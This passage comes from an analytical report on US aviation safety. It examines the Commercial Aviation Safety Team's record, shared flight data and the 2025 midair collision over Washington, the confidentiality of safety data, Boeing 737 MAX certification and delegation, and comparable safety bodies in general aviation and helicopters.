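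Reductions in risk multiply, so if everything else had halved the risk, CAST would have needed to cut the remaining risk by about two-thirds to reach the total reduction of 83 per cent. If everything else had removed two-thirds, CAST would have needed to cut the remaining risk by about half. The team could therefore have been very valuable without being responsible for most of the fall. Given the early timing and the weak measures on loss of control, that is more likely than the Collier citation's account, which credits CAST with the whole fall. The strongest case for CAST is that it got many organisations to adopt known remedies sooner and more widely than they would have separately.

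### The goal for 2025

CAST's next goal, according to another of its presentations, was to reduce US fatality risk by at least 50 per cent from 2010 to 2025. The safety record was very good for most of that period. The FAA's *Reduce Aviation Fatalities* (2021) reports 26 deaths on US commercial airlines in fiscal years 2014 to 2020.

The FAA tracks a different measure, deaths per 100 million people on board. Between 2016 and 2020 the annual rate was never above 0.8, while the FAA's targets ranged from 6.7 down to 5.7. But the 2020 target allowed only 51 deaths, fewer than a full regional jet can carry, and the FAA acknowledged that a single accident could change the rate significantly.

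That happened in January 2025, when an airliner and a military helicopter collided over Washington. The collision killed 67 people, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Strategic Plan FY 2026–2030*, and 64 of them were on the airliner. The department's *FY 2026 Annual Performance Plan* (2025) gives a rate of 0.0 for fiscal 2024 and a target of 4.4 for 2025. It labels the rate as deaths per million, apparently a mistake for deaths per 100 million. With 64 deaths, the FAA could have met the target only if US airlines had carried more than 1.4 billion people. The FAA's own figures for 2020 imply about 0.9 billion, so it almost certainly missed the target.

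The measures also diverged worldwide in 2025. ICAO's *International Civil Aviation Organization analysis reveals major priorities for air transport safety* (2026) reports that accident and fatal accident rates fell while total deaths rose. IATA (2026), the international airlines' trade body, put fatality risk at 0.17 per million flights, up from 0.06 in 2024 and above the five-year average of 0.12.

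Whether CAST met its own goal depends on which years it averages. An MD-11 cargo aircraft crashed on take-off from Louisville, Kentucky, on 4 November 2025, the second US aircraft lost that year (NTSB, *FY2027 Budget Submission*). All three crew members died, so CAST's measure counts the crash as one full loss, the same as the airliner. A five-year average ending in 2025 includes at least two full losses, or at least 0.4 a year. That is at most a third below the 2000–2022 average of 0.6, short of the half that CAST aimed for. An average ending in 2024 would include neither crash and would look far better.

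## Shared flight data and the 2025 collision over Washington

CAST began by studying crashes, but by the 2010s it had few recent ones to study. Spande (2016) explained in an FAA presentation, *Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing*, that US airline accidents no longer had major common causes, so analysts needed more data to find risks before anyone died. They looked for it in events on routine flights, such as cockpit alarms, aircraft passing too close to each other, and mistakes that crews reported themselves.

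Past accidents were an especially poor guide to the risk of midair collisions. In a Commercial Aviation Safety Team chart of 128 serious US airline accidents from 1987 to 2011, midair collisions rank eleventh among 18 categories, far below loss of control and flight into terrain. Anyone using that chart to decide what to study would have had little reason to look at helicopters near Washington.

### How a warning sign reaches the team

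Most of the data goes into ASIAS, the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing system, which the FAA and industry started in 2007. By 2024 it had more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the board's final report on the Washington collision. ASIAS could draw on FAA radar data from more than 120 million flights, data from the aircraft themselves for more than 32 million flights, and hundreds of thousands of reports by pilots and controllers.

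Suppose an airline crew receives a collision alarm with an instruction to climb. The aircraft records the alarm, and the airline finds it later through flight data monitoring, a programme that checks recordings of ordinary flights for such events. The pilots can also report what happened. If the controller files a report too, another programme links the two accounts. The airline sends its data to ASIAS, where an outside organisation, the MITRE Corporation, removes identifying details and combines the data with other airlines' data. Each airline can then compare its record with the rest of the industry's.

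Safety staff also meet in person at InfoShare, a closed meeting that the industry sponsors and the FAA helps to run. In 2016 it was held twice a year. Airlines and manufacturers tell each other about problems and how they dealt with them. Many of the issues raised there go to CAST's measurement team for a risk assessment.

ASIAS looks for patterns and does not evaluate individual events. It is also slow. PSA Airlines, the regional airline involved in the Washington collision, told the NTSB that its data took three to six months to appear in the system.

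### What pilots get in return for reporting

Pilots and controllers have reason to keep quiet about their mistakes, because they could lose their jobs or licences. The Aviation Safety Action Program, the main reporting scheme for airline employees, encourages reporting by limiting how reports can be used. A committee of managers, union representatives and FAA staff reviews each report. If the committee accepts it, nobody can use the report as grounds for discipline, and federal rules protect it from public disclosure. Controllers have a similar scheme.

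The protection applies only if the report is timely and detailed enough for someone else to evaluate. Any violation must be inadvertent and involve no gross negligence, and the event must not appear to involve crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification. For example, a pilot who misheard an altitude can qualify.

This bargain needs careful administration because an employee might report a violation mainly to escape the penalty. In 2009 the Transportation Department's inspector general called the programme potentially valuable but "a missed opportunity", according to *DOT IG* (2009), an article in the trade magazine AIN. The auditors blamed the FAA for implementing the programme poorly and issuing guidance that allowed inconsistent use and potential abuse.

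### What the inspector general found about ASIAS

In the law it passed after the Colgan crash, Congress told the inspector general's office to assess whether the FAA could build a comprehensive store of safety data for its inspectors and analysts to use (DOT OIG, 2013). The audit found that ASIAS already received confidential data covering 95 per cent of airline operations, but that the FAA's plans to use it to predict risks were "still years away", according to AIN. Inspectors also had only limited access to the confidential data.

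By September 2020 ASIAS had data from 41 airlines, which the FAA said represented 99 per cent of airline operations, according to HSToday. But DOT OIG (2021) found that the FAA did not give inspectors national trend information that could have improved their oversight. An inspector could see that an airline had a problem without knowing whether other airlines had it too. Inspectors also made little use of the non-confidential data, partly because they had no guidance on it and partly because other FAA databases offered much the same. The FAA agreed to all three of the auditors' recommendations.

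These audits suggest that the bargain worked well for collecting data. Almost every large airline had joined long before 2025, so low participation cannot explain why the system failed to detect the danger at Washington.

### The collision of 29 January 2025

At 8:48 that evening, a PSA Airlines regional jet was about to land at Reagan National Airport when an Army Black Hawk helicopter hit it over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

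The jet was approaching runway 33, which handled about 7 per cent of landings when traffic was arriving from the south. The helicopter was on Route 4, a charted path along the river's east bank with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. The NTSB calculated that a helicopter at that height over the shoreline would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal descent to runway 33. The gap would be smaller if the helicopter were further out over the river or the jet were slightly low.

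The FAA had not designed the helicopter routes to keep helicopters and airliners apart. Three pilots from the Army battalion told investigators they had assumed that staying at or below the published altitude kept them clear of airliners. Only one of four PSA pilots interviewed, a former military pilot in the area, knew the routes in any detail.

Controllers relied heavily on visual separation, in which a pilot who reports seeing another aircraft is responsible for staying clear of it. At night, an aircraft's lights can be hard to pick out from those of a city. The jet's collision-avoidance system announced "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before impact. A command to climb or descend would normally have followed, but the system suppresses those commands when a descending aircraft is less than 900 feet above the ground, to avoid nuisance alarms. The board thought the crew would probably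 have obeyed such a command, which might have prevented the collision.

In its statement of probable cause, the board first cites the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, according to AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026). AVweb reports that the board also blames several organisations for failing to identify and address known risks. The board made 74 findings and 50 recommendations. Its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, said in NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* that the conditions for the accident had existed long before it happened.

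### The warnings beforehand

In the days and weeks after the collision, ASIAS analysts gave investigators a count of earlier encounters. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of these cases, or about once every two weeks, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

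The 15,214 encounters occurred over a period when the airport had 944,179 airline take-offs and landings, and many of them may have involved pilots who could see each other and were following the rules. The 85 closest encounters are stronger evidence of a safety problem, and all of them happened while the airliner was arriving.

The table is adapted from the NTSB's review of what different organisations had recorded about close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport.

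| Source | Period | Close calls or alerts | Who had the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 of 16,116 reports | Airlines, ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011 to August 2023 | 26 of 520 reports | FAA, ASIAS |
| Controllers' compulsory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 of 172,518 reports | FAA, ASIAS |
| Confidential reports to NASA | 1988 to 2024 | 33 reports | Public |
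| Cockpit commands to avoid a helicopter | 2021 to 2024 | 78 | Airlines, ASIAS |
| Radar, within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 | FAA, ASIAS |

The written reports were easy to overlook because only about one in 190 of the pilots' reports and one in 1,900 of the controllers' compulsory reports concerned a close call with a helicopter. The public had the weakest evidence, with 33 reports over more than three decades, or about one a year.

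Some individual reports were clear. In April 2024 an airline pilot used NASA's reporting system to report a helicopter roughly 300 feet below his aircraft on the approach from the north. Controllers had not warned the crew, and the pilot asked for better separation between airliners and helicopters on the river. The report concerned a different runway from the one in the accident, but anyone could have read it in NASA's public database.

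### Why nobody acted on them

ASIAS had identified some risk around bridges a few miles from the airport by analyzing the cockpit commands to climb or descend. But it could not detect the same risk closer to the airport, because these commands are not issued below 900 feet. On a normal three-degree descent, an aircraft is below that height for almost the last three nautical miles. Judged by these commands, the airport looked safer than average, with 13.9 per 10,000 flights compared with 21.7 nationwide.

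The milder "Traffic, traffic" alert does work at lower altitudes. Airliners near Washington recorded 5,328 of these alerts triggered by helicopters between 2021 and 2024. The true number was higher, because about half of the airliners using the airport did not save the alerts for flight data monitoring. PSA also did not require its pilots to report them.

Radar covered the gap, but the FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter and did not routinely compile its radar records of how close aircraft came to each other. In 2022 it introduced a process for examining patterns of risky encounters, then withdrew it for revision after three months. FAA rules also required a yearly review of the helicopter routes, but the agency could not produce any record of these reviews for Washington. The NTSB concluded that they would have been a chance to spot the danger.

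The Army knew even less, because it did not monitor its helicopters' flight data for safety, although Defense Department policy required it to. An Army official told the board that the department had declined to pay for the monitoring. The Army's system for reporting near misses contained no events near the airport. Yet FAA data showed that between January 2024 and January 2025, 260 of the 523 helicopter flights on the stretch of Route 4 that included the accident site went above the altitude limit at least once.

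CAST does not seem to have warned of the risk either. The Air Line Pilots Association, a founder of CAST, told investigators that it knew of no safety data showing an increased risk of these collisions at the airport. The controllers' union, also a CAST member, said its reviews of voluntary reports had not found an increased risk. If CAST had been working on the problem, at least one of these two members would very probably have known.

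CAST also had no direct power over the problem. The FAA set the helicopter routes, ran the control tower and held the radar data, much as it had controlled most of the remedies for runway incursions in the 1990s. The airlines could have pressed the FAA to move Route 4, but PSA was monitoring the airport for mistakes on the ground and had not identified the danger.

### Was it a lack of data or of action?

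In his 2026 Senate testimony, *FAA Response to the NTSB Final Report on the DCA Accident*, FAA head Bedford said the airspace system had shown warning signs before the accident. He said the problem was a failure to turn data into action, "not a lack of data."

He is right about the radar records. ASIAS analysts produced their count within weeks of the crash, so they could presumably have produced a similar one a year earlier if somebody had asked. But his explanation is incomplete. There were real gaps in the data, because some airliners did not save alerts and the Army did not monitor its own flights. He also leaves out that, before the accident, nobody had analysed the radar records in a way that would have shown officials there was something to act on.

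After the collision, the FAA immediately restricted helicopters around the airport, and in March 2025 it removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts. A year later it suspended visual separation between helicopters and aeroplanes near busy airports across the country, so controllers now have to keep them apart by radar. dpa-AFX's *New Measure To Enhance Safety Between Planes And Helicopters Near Busy Airports* reports that the suspension followed a year-long FAA review of traffic data and incident reports. The FAA had collected much the same kinds of data before the accident, which supports Bedford's point.

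In January 2026 the FAA also announced a single safety management office to take over work that five parts of the agency had done separately. FAA (2026) said this would let the agency share safety data more freely. It is too early to say whether the office will notice the next such pattern. A National Academies review that Congress commissioned found in November 2026 that some of the weaknesses persisted, according to UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026). Two days later, AIN's *Task Group* (2026) reported that the conflict over altitude requirements on the helicopter routes was still unresolved.

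### The U.S. Aviation Safety Team and its registry

The U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST), the newer structure that CAST works under, grew out of the board that governed ASIAS. The FAA had described USAST before the NTSB finished its investigation. It has one chair from industry and one from the FAA, whom the agency's head selects. It also brings in the teams for private flying, helicopters and drones.

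The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) describes how the new body handles a problem. A participant enters it in the Aerospace National Safety Issue Registry, a central database of hazards that affect several organisations or a whole part of the industry. USAST checks that the problem is real and assigns it to one of the teams, which assesses the risk and develops safety enhancements. The registry then tracks what participants do about the problem, though carrying out the enhancements remains voluntary.

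This structure fits the Washington problem better than CAST did, because it connects the airline and helicopter teams. But a registry depends on somebody recognising a hazard and entering it, and neither PSA nor the unions had recognised this one. USAST's working groups are also supposed to monitor safety data for new risks, which might have revealed the hazard if they looked at radar records as well as cockpit alarms. The Army would also have had to take part. The FAA's list of participants does not include the armed forces, though the FAA says the list is not exhaustive.

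### What the 2026 order keeps confidential

On 28 October 2026 the FAA published a final order protecting information that participants voluntarily provide through USAST. AVweb reports that the order covers safety reports, risk assessments, meeting records and information on whether participants have made recommended improvements. The public generally cannot use the Freedom of Information Act to obtain information that comes from participants other than the FAA, and the protection can last indefinitely.

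The order excludes information about possible crimes, deliberate falsification, reckless conduct, substance abuse and some other misconduct. The FAA may also publish findings with identifying details removed, for example to explain a new rule. NASA's reporting system, which has a public database, continues separately.

A chart in CAST's 2016 overview already carried a notice restricting it to CAST's use under the same federal rules. But the new confidentiality order applies to the registry, where future safety problems are supposed to be recorded, and to the progress of the measures meant to fix them.

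### The case for secrecy

The FAA's main argument for confidentiality is that participation is voluntary, so an airline can stop submitting data if it thinks a rival, a journalist or a lawyer will read it. The FAA also argued in its 2025 proposal that early information may be incomplete or unreliable. The figure of 15,214 encounters is a good example, since a headline calling them all near misses would have been wrong.

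Confidentiality also has support outside the companies it protects. Warren Randolph, a senior NTSB official, said in November 2026 that cooperation between government and industry required trust, and that protecting information was critical to building it. AIN's *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026) quotes him as saying that organisations needed to feel there would be no enforcement action. ASIAS grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, which is consistent with his view but doesn't show how many would have left under looser rules.

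### The case against it

The Washington collision shows the risk of keeping safety data among insiders. If they overlook a danger, outsiders have little chance of correcting them. Researchers could have bought commercial aircraft-tracking data, but that data relies on broadcasts that military aircraft may switch off during sensitive missions. The military made 79 per cent of the helicopter flights on the routes near the airport.

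Under a 2012 agreement, even the NTSB can ask ASIAS only for information related to specific US airline accidents. The ASIAS board had to approve each request, and the NTSB cannot publish what it receives without the board's approval. An independent investigator could therefore use the shared data to explain a crash, but not to look for risks that might cause another.

The order also makes it harder to check whether joint safety work delivers what its members promise. The 2025 proposal would protect information about whether an airline or manufacturer has adopted a measure, how it did so and what resulted. GAO's main criticism of CAST in 2000 was that it did not track commitments well enough. The public may have no way of knowing whether USAST now tracks them better.

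Outsiders may also be unable to learn which problems USAST rejected or left waiting. Under the proposal, an issue in the registry stays protected until USAST has validated it and approved it for publication, so a hazard that its members underestimate could stay hidden permanently. The exclusions for misconduct would not help, because a group can misjudge a risk without anyone behaving recklessly. By contrast, outsiders could see even the ideas that had scored badly in CAST's 2001 approach and landing report.

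The argument for secrecy is strongest for individual reports and raw company data, where publication could get someone fired or expose a business. It is weaker for the record of who has carried out agreed measures. Publishing that record might lead companies to promise less, but without it outsiders can't tell whether they kept their promises.

It is weakest for radar counts, because the FAA collects radar data itself, so no pilot or airline has to volunteer it, and a yearly total for each airport need not identify anybody. If the FAA had published such totals before 2025 and explained what they included, people outside the aviation industry could have asked why airliners and helicopters came so close together every couple of weeks. The ALERT Act, a bill that the House was considering in February 2026, contains a section on "notification of close proximity encounters and analysis of data"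 (House Armed Services Committee, *ALERT Act*, 2026).

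## The Boeing 737 MAX and the limits of trusting the manufacturer

In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf had approved much of the safety work on the aircraft. CAST did not approve any of it, but the crashes are aviation's strongest evidence against a regulator working closely with the companies it regulates.

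### Who makes the safety findings

Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, the FAA has to find that the design complies with its rules. Since 1958, Congress has let the agency delegate some of these findings to qualified people outside it, called designees. After the crashes, the Transportation Secretary appointed a panel, the Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process, to examine this system. Its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) counts about 7,500 designees, compared with about 1,340 staff in the FAA's certification service.

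Some designees are independent consultants, but Boeing has a unit of its own employees who make findings for the FAA. Boeing pays them, and the FAA supervises the unit and audits it in detail every two years. The FAA keeps some decisions for itself, such as granting exemptions and approving unproven technology, and can review any part of a project.

The FAA and Boeing divided the MAX project into 93 certification plans. The FAA first delegated 35 to Boeing and kept 58, then handed over more as its confidence in the design grew. Boeing's unit for the delegated work had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), an assessment by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators. Those engineers had to check the work the FAA kept and supervise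 the work it delegated, across all of Boeing's airliners.

The FAA also relied on Boeing's early descriptions of the aircraft when it decided which plans to keep. If Boeing made a new system sound minor, the FAA was less likely to examine it.

### How the software gained authority

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position on the wing, and in some manoeuvres they made the nose rise too easily. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

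Boeing designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight tests it found that the aircraft also handled unacceptably at low speed when close to a stall, so it extended MCAS to cover that. A stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised its maximum movement from about 0.6 to 2.5 degrees per activation. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle at which the wing met the air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

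Boeing relied on pilots to deal with a malfunction. It assumed that they would need one second to recognise the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time it would move:

**0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees**

A pilot could correct that without much trouble. But MCAS could move the stabilizer the full 2.5 degrees in just over nine seconds. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic", according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this result, and no rule required it to.

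The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting it and noted that airline pilots in a NASA study had taken substantially longer.

The review also questioned Boeing's estimate of how likely a dangerous failure was. The limit for a failure this serious was one in ten million. Boeing multiplied the chance that MCAS would fail by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in a certain part of its range of flight conditions, so MCAS could meet the limit even if it failed one time in 10,000. The reviewers said this was not standard industry practice. Boeing's assumption also did not match the two accidents, which both began in ordinary climbs after take-off.

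### What the FAA and the pilots knew

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but Boeing's information about it was spread over several documents that went to separate groups within the agency. Boeing did not update some of these documents, including the certification plans, when it extended MCAS to low speeds. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design, and important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal papers. The agency at first kept responsibility for the MCAS safety documents but later delegated it to Boeing.

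The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA therefore could not provide much of a check on MCAS before then.

Only some of this was poor communication. The House investigators found a 2013 email about a plan to describe MCAS as part of an older system, which would avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training. A Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA had agreed to the plan. In 2016 an employee in the same role, possibly the same person, asked colleagues about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, both of which later contributed to the crashes, but did not pass the concerns on to the FAA.

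Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. During certification, it removed the description of MCAS from the draft flight crew manual. The FAA board that decided what training pilots needed was therefore not fully aware of the system, and most pilots did not know it existed.

### The decision to keep flying

The day before the first crash, the same Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on another flight. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, recognised what was happening and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain did not record this remedy in the maintenance log. On 29 October the next crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

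Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for handling a runaway stabiliser to the flight manual. The order did not name MCAS. In December an FAA risk analysis estimated that, without a software fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, or roughly one every two or three years. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

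The earlier Lion Air flight gave the FAA some reason to think that the instructions would work. But the FAA was relying on pilots to recognise the failure quickly, as Boeing had in the original design. On 10 March 2019 MCAS activated four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The crew cut the electric power to the stabiliser, but could not move it by hand and switched the power back on. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The hand wheel that moves the stabiliser becomes harder to turn as the aircraft goes faster, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce those forces.

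The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so. It allowed flights to resume in November 2020, with software that compares both sensors and with simulator training for pilots.

### The defence of delegation

The Special Committee nevertheless called delegation, which Canada and Europe also use, "an appropriate and effective tool", as Aviation Week's *FAA Certification Needs Tweaks, Not Overhaul, Special Committee Says* reported. The committee argued that the FAA could not keep up with new designs using only its own staff, and that engineers who leave industry for the regulator gradually lose touch with the latest technology.

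The committee also pointed to the fall in deaths on US airlines, from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in fiscal 1996 to 0.6 in fiscal 2019. This is weak evidence for delegation, because 1996 was an unusually bad year and the later figure leaves out both MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines. MarketBeat's *Group finds aircraft approval process safe despite crashes* (2020) reports that the committee did not examine Boeing's internal messages. In some of them, employees talked about concealing problems from regulators.

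Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman who led the international review, makes a better case for delegation in *Testimony Submitted to the Senate Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee* (2019). He expected some delegation to become more necessary as regulators struggle to hire and keep experts in fast-moving technologies. His team thought that even extensive delegation could be safe if the FAA was sufficiently involved, but believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. The FAA can leave routine work to Boeing, but it needs enough experts of its own to recognise which work is not routine.

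The FAA's problems went beyond staffing. The House investigators found cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's experts at Boeing's request. In a draft internal survey, 43 per cent of the FAA safety staff who responded thought the agency delegated too much.

Boeing's designees also had conflicting duties. *FAA again under fire over MAX certification process* (Dowling, 2021) reports that the inspector general's auditors found the same engineer could work on a design and then approve it for the FAA. This is very close to companies "checking their own homework", which Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues want AI developers to avoid (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026).

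### The 2020 law and the door plug

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and significant changes to them. It also requires the FAA to approve each person a company chooses for its delegated unit, and lets the agency impose larger fines on companies that pressure those people. Earlier accusations of such pressure were part of a settlement of only $1.21 million, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

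The crashes alone may not have changed Boeing's behaviour. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that, during the work to return the MAX to service, the company improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

The law also created an expert panel to review delegation. Its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (February 2024), found that Boeing had reorganised its unit, which reduced opportunities for retaliation against the unit's members. Some opportunities remained because the company could still affect members' pay and their chances of being laid off.

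By then the MAX had had another serious failure. On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet, though nobody died. The NTSB found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for a repair and closed it without the four bolts that held it in place, and Boeing had no record of the work.

This was a manufacturing failure, and the main reforms of 2020 concerned design approval, so it is a poor test of whether regulators would have caught something like MCAS under the new law. But it does show that ending delegation is not enough. Since 2019, FAA inspectors, not Boeing's designees, had issued the final airworthiness certificate for every new MAX, including this one. The inspectors could not see that bolts were missing behind a finished cabin wall, and no paperwork indicated a need to check.

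The FAA then limited MAX production and sent more inspectors to the factory. Later that year the inspector general reported weaknesses that limited the agency's ability to find and resolve Boeing's production problems, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*, from the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the final certificates itself.

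### How delegation differs from CAST

Delegation and CAST both depend on the knowledge of people who work for the industry, but they use it differently.

| | Delegation on the MAX | CAST |
|---|---|---|
| Are competitors in the room? | No, only Boeing and the FAA | Yes, including Boeing and Airbus |
| What do they judge? | One company's product | A hazard that many companies share |
| Who pays for an unwelcome finding? | Mainly the manufacturer | Usually several organisations |
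| Who can overrule the result? | The FAA | The FAA, by writing a rule |

The cost of a finding to the manufacturer probably matters most. If a designee had insisted on a second sensor or simulator training, Boeing would have faced extra expense and delay while competing with Airbus for orders. A CAST measure can also be expensive, but it usually applies to rival companies as well, so a manufacturer has less to lose by agreeing. CAST also includes airlines and pilots' unions, which have good reason to object if a manufacturer wants to leave something out of the manual.

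These advantages would be hard to bring into certification. Inspecting a company's design means examining its details, and Boeing would not willingly show Airbus the details of an unfinished flight-control system.

The FAA had the formal power to overrule Boeing and could have taken back the MCAS documents at any time, but it didn't because it did not understand what it had delegated. CAST is more likely to fail by doing too little, since a member can refuse to pay for a measure. Failed delegation is more dangerous in one respect, because it can give an unsafe aircraft official approval.

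CAST's work covered the design of new aircraft but not their certification. Its 2014 plan on loss of control included three features for new designs, but only the FAA and its designees could decide whether a particular aircraft met the rules. The MAX was being certified when the plan came out. CAST had identified confusion about automation as a common factor in loss-of-control accidents, but it had no authority to examine the new automation that Boeing was adding to the 737.

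## The same model in private flying, helicopters and cars

Private flying, helicopters and cars also have joint safety bodies that resemble CAST or its data system. In each, companies or pilots' groups work with a regulator and mostly avoid new rules. But these industries differ from the airlines in size, money and data, so comparing them with CAST helps show what its results depended on.

### Private flying and its easy targets

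Between 1988 and 1997, general aviation (in which GAO included air taxis) accounted for 98 per cent of the fatal aircraft accidents in the United States and 82 per cent of the deaths. Safer Skies gave general aviation its own steering committee, now called the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee (GAJSC).

The committee refused the 80 per cent goal that CAST had accepted. Representatives of private flying argued that their pilots varied so much in experience that such a cut would be impossible without grounding the fleet. One of them told GAO that many people feared any firm goal would lead to more regulation and less growth. The representatives also objected to using an accident rate, because the FAA estimated private flying hours from a voluntary survey.

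The committee therefore set its goal as a number of fatal accidents. These had averaged 379 a year in 1996–98, and the committee projected 437 in 2007 if flying grew by 1.6 per cent a year. Its goal was 350, 20 per cent below the projection. But there had been only 354 in 1999, so private flying could meet the goal with just four fewer fatal accidents than in that year, though with more traffic. The interim goal of 379 for each of the next three years was 7 per cent above the 1999 figure.

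GAO used a newer growth forecast and projected 484 accidents in 2007. An 80 per cent cut would have reduced that to 97. The auditors agreed that this was probably unachievable, but they wanted a goal that pushed people to improve. The FAA accepted the criticism and said it would review the goal when the data improved.

Unlike CAST's analysis teams, the private flying teams considered from the start what a safety measure would cost, whether it would need new rules and whether pilots would accept it, and they mostly chose training. This made sense for pilots who pay for their own equipment, but it meant that a team could drop an expensive device early even if it was effective.

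The teams had trouble measuring results as well. Few private aircraft carried flight recorders, and many accident reports lacked the detail needed to find root causes. The weather team divided its plan into 49 parts, only one of which had a specific numerical measure of success. The terrain team wanted better markings on wires and towers and planned to judge them by whether fewer aircraft hit such obstacles, but it did not say how many had hit them in the past. Some groups also lacked the staff to work on several teams at once.

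### The record in private flying since 1999

Private flying had 1.2 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours in 1999. AOPA, the private pilots' association, put the rate at 1.24 in 2012, unchanged for a third year. Flying magazine contrasted this stagnation with CAST's success. By then the FAA and industry had revived the committee with a more data-driven approach, and it later studied loss of control in detail.

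The rate then improved. The FAA's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) gives 0.83 for fiscal 2017, 0.95 for 2019 and an estimated 0.68 for 2024, when 195 fatal accidents killed 337 people. GAJSC (2026) reports that 2025 had the lowest rate on record.

The FAA calls the committee a key factor in the improvement. The timing fits the revived committee better than the original one, but the revived committee's 46 safety enhancements are voluntary, and it promotes them mainly through a newsletter. Other things also changed, such as the FAA's installation of weather cameras in Alaska, which it credits with an 85 per cent fall in weather-related accidents there between 2007 and 2014. Pilots could check the cameras before a flight without fitting anything to their aircraft.

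The committee has continued to choose modest goals. For 2009–2018 it aimed to cut the rate by 10 per cent, to no more than one fatal accident per 100,000 hours, and AOPA's *GA industry surpasses 10-year safety goal* reports that it succeeded. The GAJSC charter then set a limit of 0.90 for 2028. The rate was already below that in 2017 and 2018, according to the FAA's figures.

In 2012 GAO warned that private flying could meet its overall goal while the riskier kinds of flying still had serious problems. AviationPros reported that amateur-built aircraft accounted for 21 per cent of fatal accidents but only 4 per cent of flying hours. Corporate flights accounted for 14 per cent of the hours but few of the fatal accidents.

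### Helicopters and the 80 per cent goal

In September 2005, 265 people from industry and government met at a helicopter safety symposium and agreed to cut accidents by 80 per cent by the end of 2016. This became the goal of the International Helicopter Safety Team, which its founders modelled on CAST. Hirschberg, who ran the Vertical Flight Society, the team's secretariat, writes in *Looking Back from 2020* (2020) that they decided to avoid regulation because it was slow and controversial. The team published guides to training, maintenance, flight data monitoring and safety management, and left operators to decide whether to use them.

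Worldwide, helicopters had 9.4 accidents per 100,000 flight hours in the baseline years, and the goal implied a rate of 1.9. AIN's *Helo Accident Rate Drops* (2009) gives a rate of 6.2 for 2008. Hirschberg gives about 6.5 for 2011, 31 per cent below the baseline, so the early progress had stalled. FlightGlobal later reported that the number of accidents worldwide had risen by 2.5 per cent a year before 2006 and fallen by 2 per cent a year since, a pace that would cut accidents by only 18 per cent in ten years.

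The United States did better. The table combines figures from Hirschberg, FlightGlobal, Helicopters Magazine and two AviationPros reports, *Helicopter Accidents Decrease in Key Regions Around the World* (2017) and *U.S. Helicopter Accident Rate Levels Off During 2017* (2018).

| US helicopters | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents per 100,000 hours | 8.3 (1999–2003) | 3.45 (2016) | −58 per cent |
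| Number of accidents | 185 (2005) | 106 (2016) | −43 per cent |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours | 1.31 (2001–05) | 0.59 (2017) | −55 per cent |

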